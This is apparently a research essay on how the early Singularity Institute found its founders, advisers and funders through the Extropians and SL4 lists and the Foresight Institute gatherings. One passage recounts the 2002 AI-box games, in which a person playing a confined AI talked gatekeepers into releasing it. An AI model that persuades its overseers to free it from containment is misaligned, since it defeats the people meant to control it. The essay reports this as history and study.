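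In 1999 Harvey Newstrom reminded Yudkowsky that the list had once been for paying members only, that its rules had forbidden copying posts to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early ones. Yudkowsky replied in mock fury that they had thrown away five years of posts by some of the most intelligent people on the planet. The early list was therefore about as private as a Foresight weekend, and its archive is little help with ideas from before 1996.

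By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a smaller and more practical list. On 23 March, in *NOW: What needs doing*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians for a foundation with a few million dollars to turn his AI design into code. He also asked for a private list where people could discuss business and their own finances, and said he would create it himself if nobody offered to host it by Sunday.

Yudkowsky announced the new list on 5 April in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) and set the launch for 11 April. The charter in the same message gives the date as Sunday 11 March, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also has 11 March. But 11 March was a Thursday, and he was still looking for a host twelve days later, so April must be right.

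According to the charter, people complained that the Extropians list had too little about what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to act. Yudkowsky would therefore approve each new member himself. He hoped to attract "Internet tycoons", and since Singularitarians had more brains than money, he would relax his standards for any vaguely interested millionaire. The charter also limited each argument to an article, a response and the author's answer, after which members had to write a new article or move to the Extropians list. In *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he denied that the list was only for the rich, but turned away people who were merely curious, because others would share fewer business ideas in front of them.

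The charter excluded philosophy and ethics, with narrow exceptions, so members trying to build a superhuman AI had little room on their own list to discuss what it should value. That argument stayed on the Extropians list. In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that, given enough superintelligence, he would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas he had started with. He accepted that other people had to consider that a very powerful mind might still depend on its starting conditions. He later changed his mind on this question.

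SL4, the list Yudkowsky started in February 2000, took its name from "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how much future technology a person can contemplate comfortably. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said that advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again.

People on these lists also ran a kind of experiment, without having to travel. In the notes for his May 2000 session, Voss had worried that a confined AI might persuade someone to act for it. In 2002 Yudkowsky played such an AI in a text conversation while another person, the gatekeeper, decided whether to release it. According to the *Timeline*, Nathan Russell released him in March. David McFadzean, who had introduced the Calgary group to idea futures, did the same in July. Two games against a persuasive human are weak evidence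 of how often an AI would succeed, but they showed that at least some people who intend to keep an AI confined can be talked into releasing it.

### Hanson's debate on the Singularity, September 1998

Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test the idea properly. In the summer of 1998 he asked people to criticize one version of it, Vernor Vinge's. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, limited each comment to 1,500 words and invited everyone on the Extropians list to join the debate that would follow. The debate began on 6 September and lasted two weeks.

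*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names all 34 people Hanson asked for comments. They included Drexler, Bostrom, Mark Miller, Yudkowsky, Minsky, Moravec and the statistician I. J. Good, who had written about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Only thirteen sent comments, so the list is better evidence of whom Hanson could reach by email than of who took part. But Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all took part, 20 months before Foresight's "Confronting Singularity" weekend.

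The main dispute was about speed. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, accepted that superhuman minds might be hard for people to understand but doubted that they would cause a sudden jump. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that the rate of progress had not increased much over the past century even though computer processors had become much faster.

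Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still be too weak to matter much, and that their total power would overtake that of human brains within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, if computing power kept growing at its existing rate, the economy might double about every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but he wasn't sure it was as fast as Vinge meant.

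Hanson then took up an argument from one of Yudkowsky's essays. Suppose that human-level computers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers are themselves computers, so they now think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. With a fixed two-year doubling time, speed would only quadruple in the same period.

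The argument assumes that doubling the research effort halves the time to the next doubling. Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the pace of improvement in computers had not risen with it. He also doubted that hiring twice as many chip researchers next year would make chips improve twice as fast. Damien Sullivan, a student, added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. So far, that feedback had produced steady exponential growth.

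Yudkowsky conceded that this was an illustration and not a realistic forecast, since no law guaranteed that the doublings would continue. He said his real argument was that technology that improves intelligence also improves the ability to make more such technology. Hanson's evidence is strong against the simple formula but weaker against this broader claim, because history has no example of researchers who could redesign their own minds.

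Bostrom's comment was closer to later work on AI risk. He argued that some things about the world after a Singularity could be predicted, because a superintelligence would keep whatever values its creators gave it rather than rebel and choose worthier ones. In principle, it could try to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing. He also mentioned that its makers could give it values they didn't intend. These ideas were therefore circulating among list members well before Voss and Hall led sessions on them in Palo Alto.

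The debate soon moved to other subjects. Hanson wanted Vinge to defend his own claims, but Vinge was teaching and had warned that his replies might be slow and brief. Yudkowsky argued that a defence by someone else should count too. By 16 September Hanson had given up. He wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that Vinge's concept was less specific than he had assumed. Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody in biblical verse in which everyone sees the Singularity through their own profession, and at the end "they are still debating".

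Some members dealt with the problem by starting more lists. *Singularity mailing list* (1998), a message from the same month, advertises one on achieving superintelligence and another on surviving the Singularity. Hanson also complained that Drexler had expressed dramatic opinions in private about the timing of nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had never defended them in public. So even people on the lists were learning some of what mattered to them outside the lists.

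### "The Plan to Singularity"

In June 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had begun a document on how to get from the existing software industry to a superhuman AI. By October he was imagining a body called the "Singularity Institute". In *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), the institute asks in July 2007 to borrow all the spare computing power on the planet for a day, and announces the next day that it is testing an AI.

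Yudkowsky posted the finished plan on 1 January 2000. The announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), gave a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". He had chosen the date to beat nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that he expected nanotechnology by about 2010 at the current rate of progress, and AI not until 2020. He thought nanotechnology would soon lead to a war that could kill everyone, so AI had to come about ten years early.

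The plan was to get an industry to do most of the work. Volunteers would develop an open-source AI architecture called Aicore and a new programming language called Flare. Early versions would help programmers find bugs, and companies would adopt them to save money. More users would bring more volunteers and improvements, until the AI could program well enough to rewrite itself. By this point Yudkowsky had dropped the idea of running the final program across the whole internet, partly because it would attract regulators.

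A nonprofit institute would fund the first developers and collect donations. Yudkowsky guessed that it could start with about $100,000 and run for three years on $300,000. He judged the scale partly from Foresight, which had spent $404,000 in 1997. He also hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI" and wished he had a detailed history of Foresight to work from. Foresight was clearly a model for him, but he could have learned all this from its publications without attending a gathering.

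Yudkowsky thought a lot about who would control the institute. He feared a board of donors who liked the sound of the Singularity but would lose their nerve when the AI was ready and demand unworkable safety rules like Asimov's laws. To guard against this, he wanted the institute to publish its code and accounts so that the engineers could leave and start another one. In January 2000 he saw a board that could stop a dangerous project as one of the main dangers, whereas many people would now see it as a safeguard.

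The first reaction on the list was friendly. Grigg congratulated Yudkowsky on his "magnum opus" and joked that taking control of things might upset the powers that be. Another member noticed that he had forgotten to remove the "draft" labels. Within two days, Yudkowsky had reached version 1.0.2.

Much of the plan didn't last the year:

| Proposal in January 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit Singularity Institute | Founded in July 2000 |
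| Someone other than Yudkowsky as founder | He became one of the founders |
| Open-source development of the AI | Replaced by a plan for a private research team |
| An AI industry to speed up the work | Judged possibly unnecessary |
| The Flare programming language | Launched in July 2001, cancelled in 2003 |
| A self-improving AI by 2005 to 2010 | Did not happen |

Yudkowsky attributed the change of strategy to the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", which he hurried to finish for the May 2000 gathering. It covered how to build a general intelligence, especially a "seed" AI that could understand and rewrite its own source code. He announced version 2.0a on Foresight's discussion site, in a post on *Name This Server!*, and said he might revise it again before the weekend. The 179-kilobyte paper was a lot for guests to read in a day or so.

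While working on seed AI, Yudkowsky came to think that a small team might be enough to build it. In January 2001 he told the Extropians he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a "Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, another member, asked where the project plans, funding and staffing were. The powerful AI systems that companies eventually built took far more money and computing power than Yudkowsky expected.

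Yudkowsky published a first version of the paper in 1998, and 14 months before the May 2000 weekend he asked for a foundation to carry out the design. So neither the design nor the idea of an institute came from that meeting.

### Who could take part, and what they told each other

By the late 1990s anyone with an email account could read the Extropians list for free, and members wrote from Germany, Sweden and Australia. For most of them, the gatherings were expensive and far away. When Grigg forwarded the invitation to the May 2000 weekend, he complained that he missed everything by "being poor and living in Alaska". Eugene Leitl, writing from Munich, thought the fee of more than $600 would be better spent on books.

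Free email still left many people out. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *a double feature on the extropians* (2023) was the right age to have joined but had poor English and no regular internet access until 2004.

People who went to the gatherings reported back. Grigg had asked for an account of the weekend, and Brian Atkins sent one within days. Atkins found the event "great" for networking, funding and meeting people he knew only by name. He learned little because, in his view, most participants were less well informed than some people on the list. Very few wanted to speed up the Singularity, and many seemed to expect a future like *Star Trek*. He was disappointed that Foresight was still so focused on nanotechnology. He also wrote that Minsky and Kurzweil hadn't turned up, so Minsky can't have led the robotics session that Foresight had tentatively assigned him.

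Atkins's account is unusually good evidence because he wrote it right after the weekend and before he had an institute to promote. It is still one man's view of an event with many parallel sessions, and he judged the other guests by how closely they agreed with him.

Minsky did come in September. The next month Atkins told the Extropians that Minsky had heard Yudkowsky's talk "on friendly AI", which suggests that the talk covered safety even though Foresight's description mentioned only speed. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by Minsky's thinking on the subject. He recalled Minsky saying roughly that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe people out along the way.

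The following year Yudkowsky and Bostrom both published versions of this example, with a different or unnamed mathematical problem. Minsky probably made the remark at the September gathering, which would make it the clearest case of an idea going from a gathering to the lists and then into print. Minsky's version also shows how a harmless request could end in disaster, which Bostrom's park benches don't, because a mathematician might well ask for a proof but nobody would ask for a universe full of benches.

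Messages also passed between the lists. In October 2000, during an argument about dangerous AI, Atkins forwarded an SL4 post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to the Extropians. He assured a worried member that the Singularity Institute had no plans to use evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by trial and error.

### Money and trust

Yudkowsky estimated in his plan that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one person who would help, or perhaps 100 if the readers already took advanced technology seriously. At that rate, the 2,000 people who posted to the Extropians list over eight years would yield between 2 and 20 helpers, plus some from readers who never posted. That might be enough people to start an institute, but few of the helpers were likely to be rich.

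The charter of the Singularitarian list was an attempt to solve this problem, but a tycoon had to hear of the list before applying to join it. Yudkowsky decided that approaching famous people directly was hopeless, because most of them refused unsolicited contact to preserve their sanity. He thought they would have to read an article and get in touch themselves. The only other method he suggested for individual donors was persuasion in private interviews.

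At a gathering, someone with a project could talk to people with money over lunch. Technanogy, a nanotechnology investment firm backed by Ted Waitt of the computer company Gateway, sponsored the May 2000 weekend. In the invitation that Grigg forwarded, Foresight told readers they had to meet people "before they can offer you that dream job".

Trust was harder to build by email as well. Yudkowsky asked Singularitarian members to treat posts as semi-confidential and expelled anyone who published them, but he couldn't stop anyone from copying a message. He also saw some use in visiting people, and in March 1999 he thought it might be worth paying for a flight and a hotel to corner the staff of Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and shout at them about how warlike humanity is. Zyvex's owner, Jim Von Ehr, had co-founded the Feynman Grand Prize and was on Peterson's list of expected guests for the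 1997 gathering.

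## Where the founders, advisers and funders met

Yudkowsky needed colleagues and money, and a Foresight gathering was a sensible place to look for both. Comparing each person's first known contact online with their first known link to a Foresight meeting helps show whether he found them there. A gathering was necessary for a connection if the connection probably would not have formed without it, helpful if it strengthened or sped up one that was likely anyway, and incidental if the people already knew each other or met some other way.

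### The founding in July 2000

The Singularity Institute was created about two months after the "Confronting Singularity" weekend, which ended on 21 May 2000. Yudkowsky dates its creation to July in a note added to "The Plan to Singularity", and other sources give the exact date as either 22 or 27 July.

*Yudkowsky*, the copy of the institute's 2005 Wikipedia article, names two founders, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* adds a third, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). Neither explains how she became involved.

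The institute was founded after the gathering, but its founders already knew each other from the Extropians list before that weekend, and Yudkowsky had wanted such an organization since at least March 1999.

The founders also had no official part in the gathering. The Foresight Institute published the names of the people it hoped would lead or record the sessions, and the list doesn't include Yudkowsky or Atkins, even for the sessions on AI. Atkins certainly went, and Yudkowsky probably did too, since he had hurried to finish a paper for it and Grigg expected him to be there. However, Atkins's account of the weekend doesn't mention Yudkowsky.

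In January Yudkowsky wanted somebody else to found the institute, but by July he was founding it himself. He and Atkins must have agreed to go ahead at some point in those months, and the Wikipedia article mentions "extended discussions" beforehand. No account of the founding places the decision at the Palo Alto gathering, and they incorporated the institute in Atlanta. The gathering may still have helped, since a weekend in the same hotel would have been a good opportunity to talk for two people who otherwise wrote to each other.

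### What Atkins thought of the weekend

Five days after the gathering ended, John Clark, a member of the Extropians list, wrote that he had seen no reports of it and asked how it had been. Atkins replied that evening.

He thought the weekend had been great for networking and funding, but he had learned little. He accepted that some guests were experts in their own fields, but their opinions even about the near future weren't "anything to write home about", and their conservatism surprised him.

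Atkins partly blamed the format. He found the group discussions chaotic and noisy, and few covered anything he had not already seen discussed elsewhere.

He had hoped Foresight would expand from nanotechnology to other routes to a Singularity, but he considered it a benefit that he now knew its position.

The rest of the post is about nanotechnology as a business. The sponsor, Technanogy, was starting with "nano aluminum", an ingredient for a powerful solid rocket fuel. Atkins reported that it might allow a single-stage rocket to reach orbit for $50 to $100 a pound. The Foresight Institute put the current price at $10,000 a pound, at least 100 times as much, in its notes for that weekend's session on space. But the company was first refitting Stinger missiles and other conventional weapons. The weekend's programme also included a session on controlling nanotechnology weapons.

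Atkins closed by saying the food was pretty good and San Francisco traffic had become far worse since his last visit in 1996.

Leitl answered within two hours. He thought it was too early to form business alliances at such an event, because most of the first companies in the field would "burn out for sure".

Atkins's praise for the funding side suggests that he was already thinking about money in May, though as an entrepreneur he may have had a business in mind. His disappointment with Foresight at the gathering may have done more to encourage the founding of a separate institute. If Foresight had been willing to take on AI, someone who wanted to speed up the Singularity could have worked within an organization that already had members, an office and a conference. Atkins had just learned that it would not, which would have strengthened the case for starting a new one. This is a guess, since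 the post doesn't mention starting anything, and Yudkowsky had already wanted his own organization for more than a year.

### The first donors

The institute did not accept donations until April 2001, when it obtained tax-exempt status. Its founders presumably funded it for the first eight months. Yudkowsky had started the Singularitarian list hoping to attract people who had made money from the internet, and his co-founder Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, roughly fit that description.

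Members of the Extropians list heard early that the institute could take money, when Yudkowsky (2001) posted *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* shortly after midnight on 8 April. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* carries a longer version, which reminds readers to attend the Singularity session at "this weekend's" gathering. The gathering began on 20 April, so list members seem to have heard at least a week before Foresight's readers.

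The two versions suggest that Yudkowsky saw the audiences differently. On the Extropians list he gave the news, two links and one line about the horizon coming closer. For Foresight's readers he explained that the institute was analysing AI that could improve itself, had begun to urge other AI projects to take up Friendly AI, and in the long run meant to "directly implement the Singularity" by building and teaching the first AI to surpass humans. He evidently expected Foresight's site to reach people who did not know this yet, and these were the people a gathering might turn into donors.

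Whether it did is hard to establish for 2001, but there is a list of donors from three years later. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, thanked everyone who had given in March and April of that year. There were nine donors, one of them anonymous. Edwin Evans gave $7,000. The other single gifts came to $1,600, and five people had pledged between $10 and $150 a month. If the monthly donors paid in both months, the total was

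$7,000 + $1,600 + 2 × $280 = $9,160,

of which Evans provided about three-quarters.

None of the eight named donors appears on Foresight's published session lists for either gathering in 2000, but those lists leave out ordinary guests, so this is weak evidence about where the donors came from. The bulletin gives a better idea of how the institute kept its supporters. Emerson sent it to the SL4 list and invited volunteers to an online chat every Sunday evening. He also sought donors to match $10,000 in gifts toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. Jason Joachim, who was already giving every month, made the first pledge, of $2,000.

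Some of these small donors later did more for the institute. A Michael Wilson gave $200 that spring, and on 1 June the institute announced a British software engineer of the same name as its second researcher. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Evans and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn offered in December 2010 to match up to $125,000 in donations. It is unknown how Evans first heard of the institute, though this would be more useful to know for him than for any other early donor.

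### Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the online payments company PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to the institute between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and other donors gave enough to claim the full amount. By comparison, the institute's 2004 salary appeal had raised $35,000 over three months. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers on 13 February 2006, and he and later his foundation remained important funders until 2015. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes a party for about 100 people at Thiel's San Francisco house in September 2007, held to open that year's Singularity Summit, the institute's public conference.

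Thiel and Yudkowsky were on the same Foresight Institute programme more than five years before the matching drive. The institute scheduled Thiel for 1:30 p.m. on Sunday 10 September 2000, to speak about freeing money from political and other restrictions, and Yudkowsky for 3:45 p.m. that day.

They would have had several chances to talk. After each lecture and its questions, Foresight set aside 15 minutes for anyone to go to the front and chat with the speaker. There was also a coffee break just before Yudkowsky's turn, and both men could presumably have attended the speakers' dinner on the Friday evening. Foresight advertised the weekend for only 150 people and tried to keep at least half the time free for informal discussion.

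However, the gathering also had a room where guests could make deals or show off gadgets during talks they wanted to skip, and the programme came with a warning that it was "subject to many changes at any time". Thiel could have left after his own talk, before Yudkowsky spoke. It is still unclear where the two men first talked.

Thiel's company, PayPal, was in touch with Foresight before Yudkowsky had an institute to promote. The programme for September 1999 included PayPal demonstrations. In May 2000 Foresight listed Luke Nosek, another PayPal founder, as the leader of a session called "Encrypted Private Currency: Avoiding Government Panic", on whether governments would worsen the effects of electronic cash on privacy. These items were about payments, so PayPal's founders had good reasons to come to Palo Alto that had nothing to do with AI, and their presence doesn't show any early interest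 in Yudkowsky's work. But someone who came to talk about electronic money might stay for a talk about AI, even though he would have had no reason to subscribe to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence.

The main difficulty is the long gap before the first known donation. Thiel's finances explain part of it. In 2000 he was running a young company that was losing money, and he became rich only when eBay bought PayPal in 2002. That leaves three years unexplained. The institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in February 2005, and the matching drive began ten months later. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* treats both the move and Thiel's support as achievements of Tyler Emerson's time as executive director, which began in 2004. A conversation in 2000 might have made Thiel easier to approach, but the institute's move to his area and the arrival of someone whose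 job was to raise money came closer in time to the gift.

Thiel has described his interest in general terms. On a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Singularity Summit, covered by The New Atlantis, he said he had known since he was young that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that it was natural to get on board once he found out about the Singularity. In that remark, he did not say when or where he found out.

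On present evidence, the September 2000 gathering may have helped. A single dated letter or email could change the assessment of this tie more than of any other in this history, because so much of the institute's later money was involved.

### The advisory board

The Singularity Institute announced its advisory board on 14 October 2004, with Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson as its first two members. Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, joined later that year. These appointments came more than four years after the institute was founded, so they are evidence of who was willing to support it publicly once it had a record, but little evidence of how it started.

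**Christine Peterson** has the closest connection to the gatherings, since she ran them. Before she became an adviser, she had put Yudkowsky on the programme of at least one gathering every year from 2000 to 2003. In September 2000, an hour and a half after Yudkowsky's talk began, she and Tom Bell were due to close the weekend by asking whether nanotechnology, AI and the Singularity were really so scary.

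She and Yudkowsky had other ways of knowing each other. Her invitation had gone to the Extropians list in 1997, and both posted news on Foresight's website in May 2000. An email from Yudkowsky to Foresight's office might eventually have led to the same appointment. But an adviser puts her own reputation behind an organization, and she had been able to watch him answer her members' questions. The gatherings clearly helped here, and this is the only tie that may have depended on them.

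**Nick Bostrom** was connected to Yudkowsky by September 1998, when both took part in Hanson's debate. *A double feature on the extropians* counts both among the prominent Extropians, along with Hanson and Drexler. Bostrom's first known place on a Foresight programme came later, in May 2000, and the gathering of April 2001 helped him with his paper on existential risk.

The inventor **Ray Kurzweil** was also a Foresight donor. In early 2001 Foresight identified him as a Senior Associate, and he had recently spoken at one of its technical conferences. According to *Yudkowsky*, Kurzweil's new website published the Singularity Institute's short paper "What is Friendly AI?" on 3 May 2001, eleven days after the April gathering closed. This may have been agreed that weekend or just as easily by email, since a new site about the Singularity needed articles and the Singularity Institute needed readers.

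Kurzweil's books probably did more for the institute than any meeting with him. The Wikipedia article attributes part of the institute's early growth to the success of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and of a book by Moravec. People who read about intelligent machines in a bestseller could then look for an organization that worked on them. The Foresight connection may have contributed to Kurzweil's decision to become an adviser.

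**Aubrey de Grey** has no known link to the early gatherings, and he is not on the session lists for May or September 2000. A more obvious meeting place is TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference, held in Toronto in August 2004. Emerson announced that the Singularity Institute would sponsor it and send members, and he listed de Grey and Bostrom, who chaired the association, among the speakers. About ten weeks later Bostrom was on the advisory board, and de Grey joined before the end of the year. The timing doesn't prove that anyone recruited them in Toronto, but it is a much closer connection than any between de Grey and Foresight.

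### An outsider who joined and an insider who did not

Tyler Emerson, the institute's second full-time employee, became executive director in March 2004. He came to the institute through a different conference series, having helped John Smart organize the first of the Accelerating Change Conferences, which were yearly meetings at Stanford University on the speed of technological change.

Foresight may still have contributed indirectly to Emerson's appointment, since Smart and Yudkowsky may have become acquainted through its meetings. Smart had his own sessions at the May 2000 gathering, and that September he spoke immediately before Yudkowsky. But by 2003 Smart could bring people together without Foresight. His conference met a few miles from Foresight's usual hotels and attracted people with similar interests, one of whom later ran the Singularity Institute. This is some of the best evidence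 about what would have happened without Foresight's gatherings, because another meeting played the role that supporters of the venue account credit to Foresight.

Few guests in May 2000 had more to do with AI than Peter Voss. The Foresight Institute gave him two sessions on the subject and assigned him to help record the session on uploading. His notes on runaway AI are close to what Yudkowsky published a year later. If the gatherings had been a recruiting ground for the institute, Voss would have been an obvious recruit.

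Voss agreed with Yudkowsky about the problem and came to the same weekend gathering, but he doesn't appear among the institute's founders, early staff or first four advisers. *Yudkowsky* mentions a volunteer coordinator and the founder of a Canadian branch, but not Voss. He may have helped informally or preferred to build AI himself.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became the second important early centre for work on AI risk. Four years earlier he had tried out his ideas about human extinction at a Foresight side meeting, which raises the question of whether he also found money or staff in Palo Alto.

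*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) attributes the institute's initial funding to James Martin, a writer on computing who had endowed a school at Oxford to study the problems of the century. Sandberg gives Martin the main role in explaining how the institute came about and does not give Foresight a role. Martin thought civilization would either succeed or fail in the twenty-first century, and he took a personal interest in Bostrom's group. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford research centre founded in 2003, hosted the new institute and shared offices with it. The institute's first major project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding, dealt with the ethics of enhancing human abilities.

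Appointments also went through the university. In its first years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Academics from outside the institute sat on the panels that chose some of them, so candidates had to look respectable to people who might never have heard of the Singularity.

Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute included people he had known for years. Anders Sandberg worked there as a researcher, Robin Hanson became a research associate, and Drexler took part in a seminar in 2012. All four men were on Hanson's list for the 1998 debate, seven years before the institute opened, so Bostrom could have asked any of them to take part without having gone to a gathering.

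The Oxford institute also began to focus on AI late. Sandberg writes that its members had long discussed the danger, but that it became a core part of their research only around 2010, after Bostrom began a book about existential risk and found that the chapter on AI kept growing. The project became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. The Foresight gatherings contributed at most some criticism of the idea of existential risk in 2001, and they were incidental to the institute's funding and appointments.

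### The people compared

Six of the 34 people on Hanson's 1998 list were also on Foresight's list of session leaders and recorders for May 2000, three of them only tentatively. They were Bostrom, Hanson, Minsky, the novelist Damien Broderick, the entrepreneur Gayle Pergamit and Nick Szabo, who was to talk about contracts enforced by software. Many introductions that a gathering might have produced had therefore already happened by email.

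A gathering seems to have been useful only for the ties with Peterson, Kurzweil and perhaps Thiel. All of these ties became formal in 2004 or later, when the institute was at least four years old. In the table below, a dash means that no contact is known, though there may have been some, particularly for people who may have read a mailing list without posting to it.

| Person | Known contact online | Known link to Foresight's meetings | What followed | Part the gatherings played |
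|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropians list, by September 1998 | Expected in May 2000; scheduled to speak that September | Co-founded the Singularity Institute, July 2000 | Incidental to meeting Atkins |
| Brian Atkins | Extropians list, several years before the founding | Attended in May 2000 | Co-founded the Singularity Institute, July 2000 | Incidental to meeting Yudkowsky; perhaps helpful to the decision |
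| Peter Thiel | – | Scheduled to speak in September 2000 | Matched donations from December 2005; adviser, February 2006 | Possibly helpful |
| Luke Nosek | – | Listed for May 2000 | No known role in the early institute | No tie to explain |
| Christine Peterson | Message to the Extropians list, 1997 | Ran the meetings | Adviser, October 2004 | Helpful, possibly needed |
| Nick Bostrom | Hanson's debate, September 1998 | Listed for May 2000; spoke in April 2001 | Adviser, October 2004; founded the Oxford institute, 2005 | Incidental |
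| Ray Kurzweil | Published the institute's paper on his website, May 2001 | Senior Associate by early 2001 | Adviser, late 2004 | Possibly helpful |
| Aubrey de Grey | – | – | Adviser, late 2004 | Probably incidental |
| Peter Voss | – | Listed for May 2000 | No known role in the early institute | No tie to explain |
| Tyler Emerson | – | Indirect, through John Smart | Executive director, March 2004 | Incidental |

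## After 2003: Vision Weekends and the Singularity Summit

AI disappeared from the main talks at Foresight's weekends in 2004, the year the Singularity Institute announced its first advisers. By 2007 the institute's own conference drew about 600 people, three times the advertised size of a Foresight gathering. In 2009 Yudkowsky started a website that brought the institute recruits. Many people still went to both organizations' meetings, but the institute no longer needed Foresight to find an audience.

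### Foresight's nanotechnology years

Yudkowsky was already looking elsewhere for staff in 2003. On 30 April, two days before that year's gathering, he told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality.

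The Foresight Institute had scheduled Aubrey de Grey to speak at that gathering the day before Yudkowsky, so the two could have met through Foresight before the Toronto conference of August 2004.

For the Vision Weekend of May 2004, the Foresight Institute planned talks on nanotechnology and a debate about whether people should use technology to enhance their abilities, but no talk on AI. Luke Nosek, whose session in 2000 was about electronic money, was scheduled to speak about molecular manufacturing. Foresight also thanked Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, for hosting one of its strategy sessions at his home. Foresight still had access to very rich people, but it wanted their help with nanotechnology.

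By the next Vision Weekend, Foresight had renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute, a name it used until early 2009. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend, Participating Members Only* (2005) is the programme for the weekend of 22 and 23 October and the four-day conference that followed. Drexler presented a plan for a technology roadmap, a congressman discussed federal policy, and a Lockheed Martin director covered military uses. The conference addressed six practical challenges, including clean energy and clean water, and investors debated how nanotechnology start-ups could survive until they had something to sell. None of the sessions was about the risks of AI. The US government was spending heavily on nanotechnology by then, which gave Foresight good reason to concentrate on that field.

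Foresight held no Vision Weekend in 2006. When the weekends resumed in November 2007, Yahoo provided its headquarters as the venue, and Foresight cut the price to $99, according to KurzweilAI's *Foresight Unconference breaks new ground* (2007). Guests in May 2000 had paid at least $395. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend 2007* (2007) describes a new format in which participants heard two talks on Saturday morning, then spent an hour with a facilitator drawing up the afternoon's timetable.

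The timetable they produced, Foresight Institute's *2007 Vision Weekend main page* (2007), lists nearly 60 sessions. Judging by their titles, only three were mainly about AI, compared with about six of the 60-odd topics in May 2000. But the Singularity Institute was well represented. Yudkowsky led a session on the cognitive biases of futurist activists, and the institute's research director, Ben Goertzel, led one on AGI and virtual worlds. Michael Anissimov, who became the institute's advocacy director in 2004, offered "Technological Armageddon".

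Older topics came up too. Tanya Jones, who had moved from Alcor to Foresight in the 1990s, talked about cryonics. Steve Vetter, who had recorded Drexler's remarks about the singularity in 1994, led a session on molecular nanotechnology (MNT) called "When will MNT happen?"

### The first Singularity Summit, May 2006

In April 2006 the Singularity Institute announced the Singularity Summit, a free one-day conference to be held at Stanford University on 13 May. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the event. The co-sponsors included the Singularity Institute, Thiel's investment firm Clarium Capital and Kurzweil's website, but not Foresight. *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (2008) credits Tyler Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the series.

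The Summit's organizers wanted publicity. They gave a press contact for business reporters and bloggers, whereas Foresight had asked for no write-ups of its weekend seven months earlier. Anyone could reserve a free seat in the lecture hall, which made the Summit much better than a members' weekend for reaching strangers, though worse for private conversation.

The press release names 13 speakers, including Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who was to appear by video link. At least eight had already been on a Foresight programme. For example, the Foresight Institute had listed Kurzweil and the investor Steve Jurvetson for April 2002, and its *Ray Kurzweil Keynote* (2004) announces another talk by Kurzweil at its conference near Washington that October.

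| Speaker announced for the Summit | Earlier Foresight programmes |
|---|---|
| Eric Drexler | Most of the gatherings, as co-founder |
| Christine Peterson | Most of the gatherings, as co-founder |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | September 2000 to May 2003 |
| John Smart | May 2000 to April 2002 |
| Nick Bostrom | May 2000; also spoke in April 2001 |
| Peter Thiel | September 2000 |
| Ray Kurzweil | April 2002; October 2004 |
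| Steve Jurvetson | April 2002, May 2003 and May 2004 |
| Cory Doctorow, Douglas Hofstadter, Bill McKibben, Max More, Sebastian Thrun | None known |

Later speaker lists omit Jurvetson, so he seems not to have spoken in the end. Without him, the count is seven of 12.

The overlap is large, but the Singularity Institute did not need Foresight's help to find most of these people in 2006. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom, Peterson, Kurzweil and Thiel were already its advisers. Smart had run a conference with Emerson. Drexler and Jurvetson are the speakers the organizers are most likely to have known mainly through Foresight, and Drexler had endorsed Yudkowsky's work in 2001. If the gatherings helped assemble this group, they did so years earlier.

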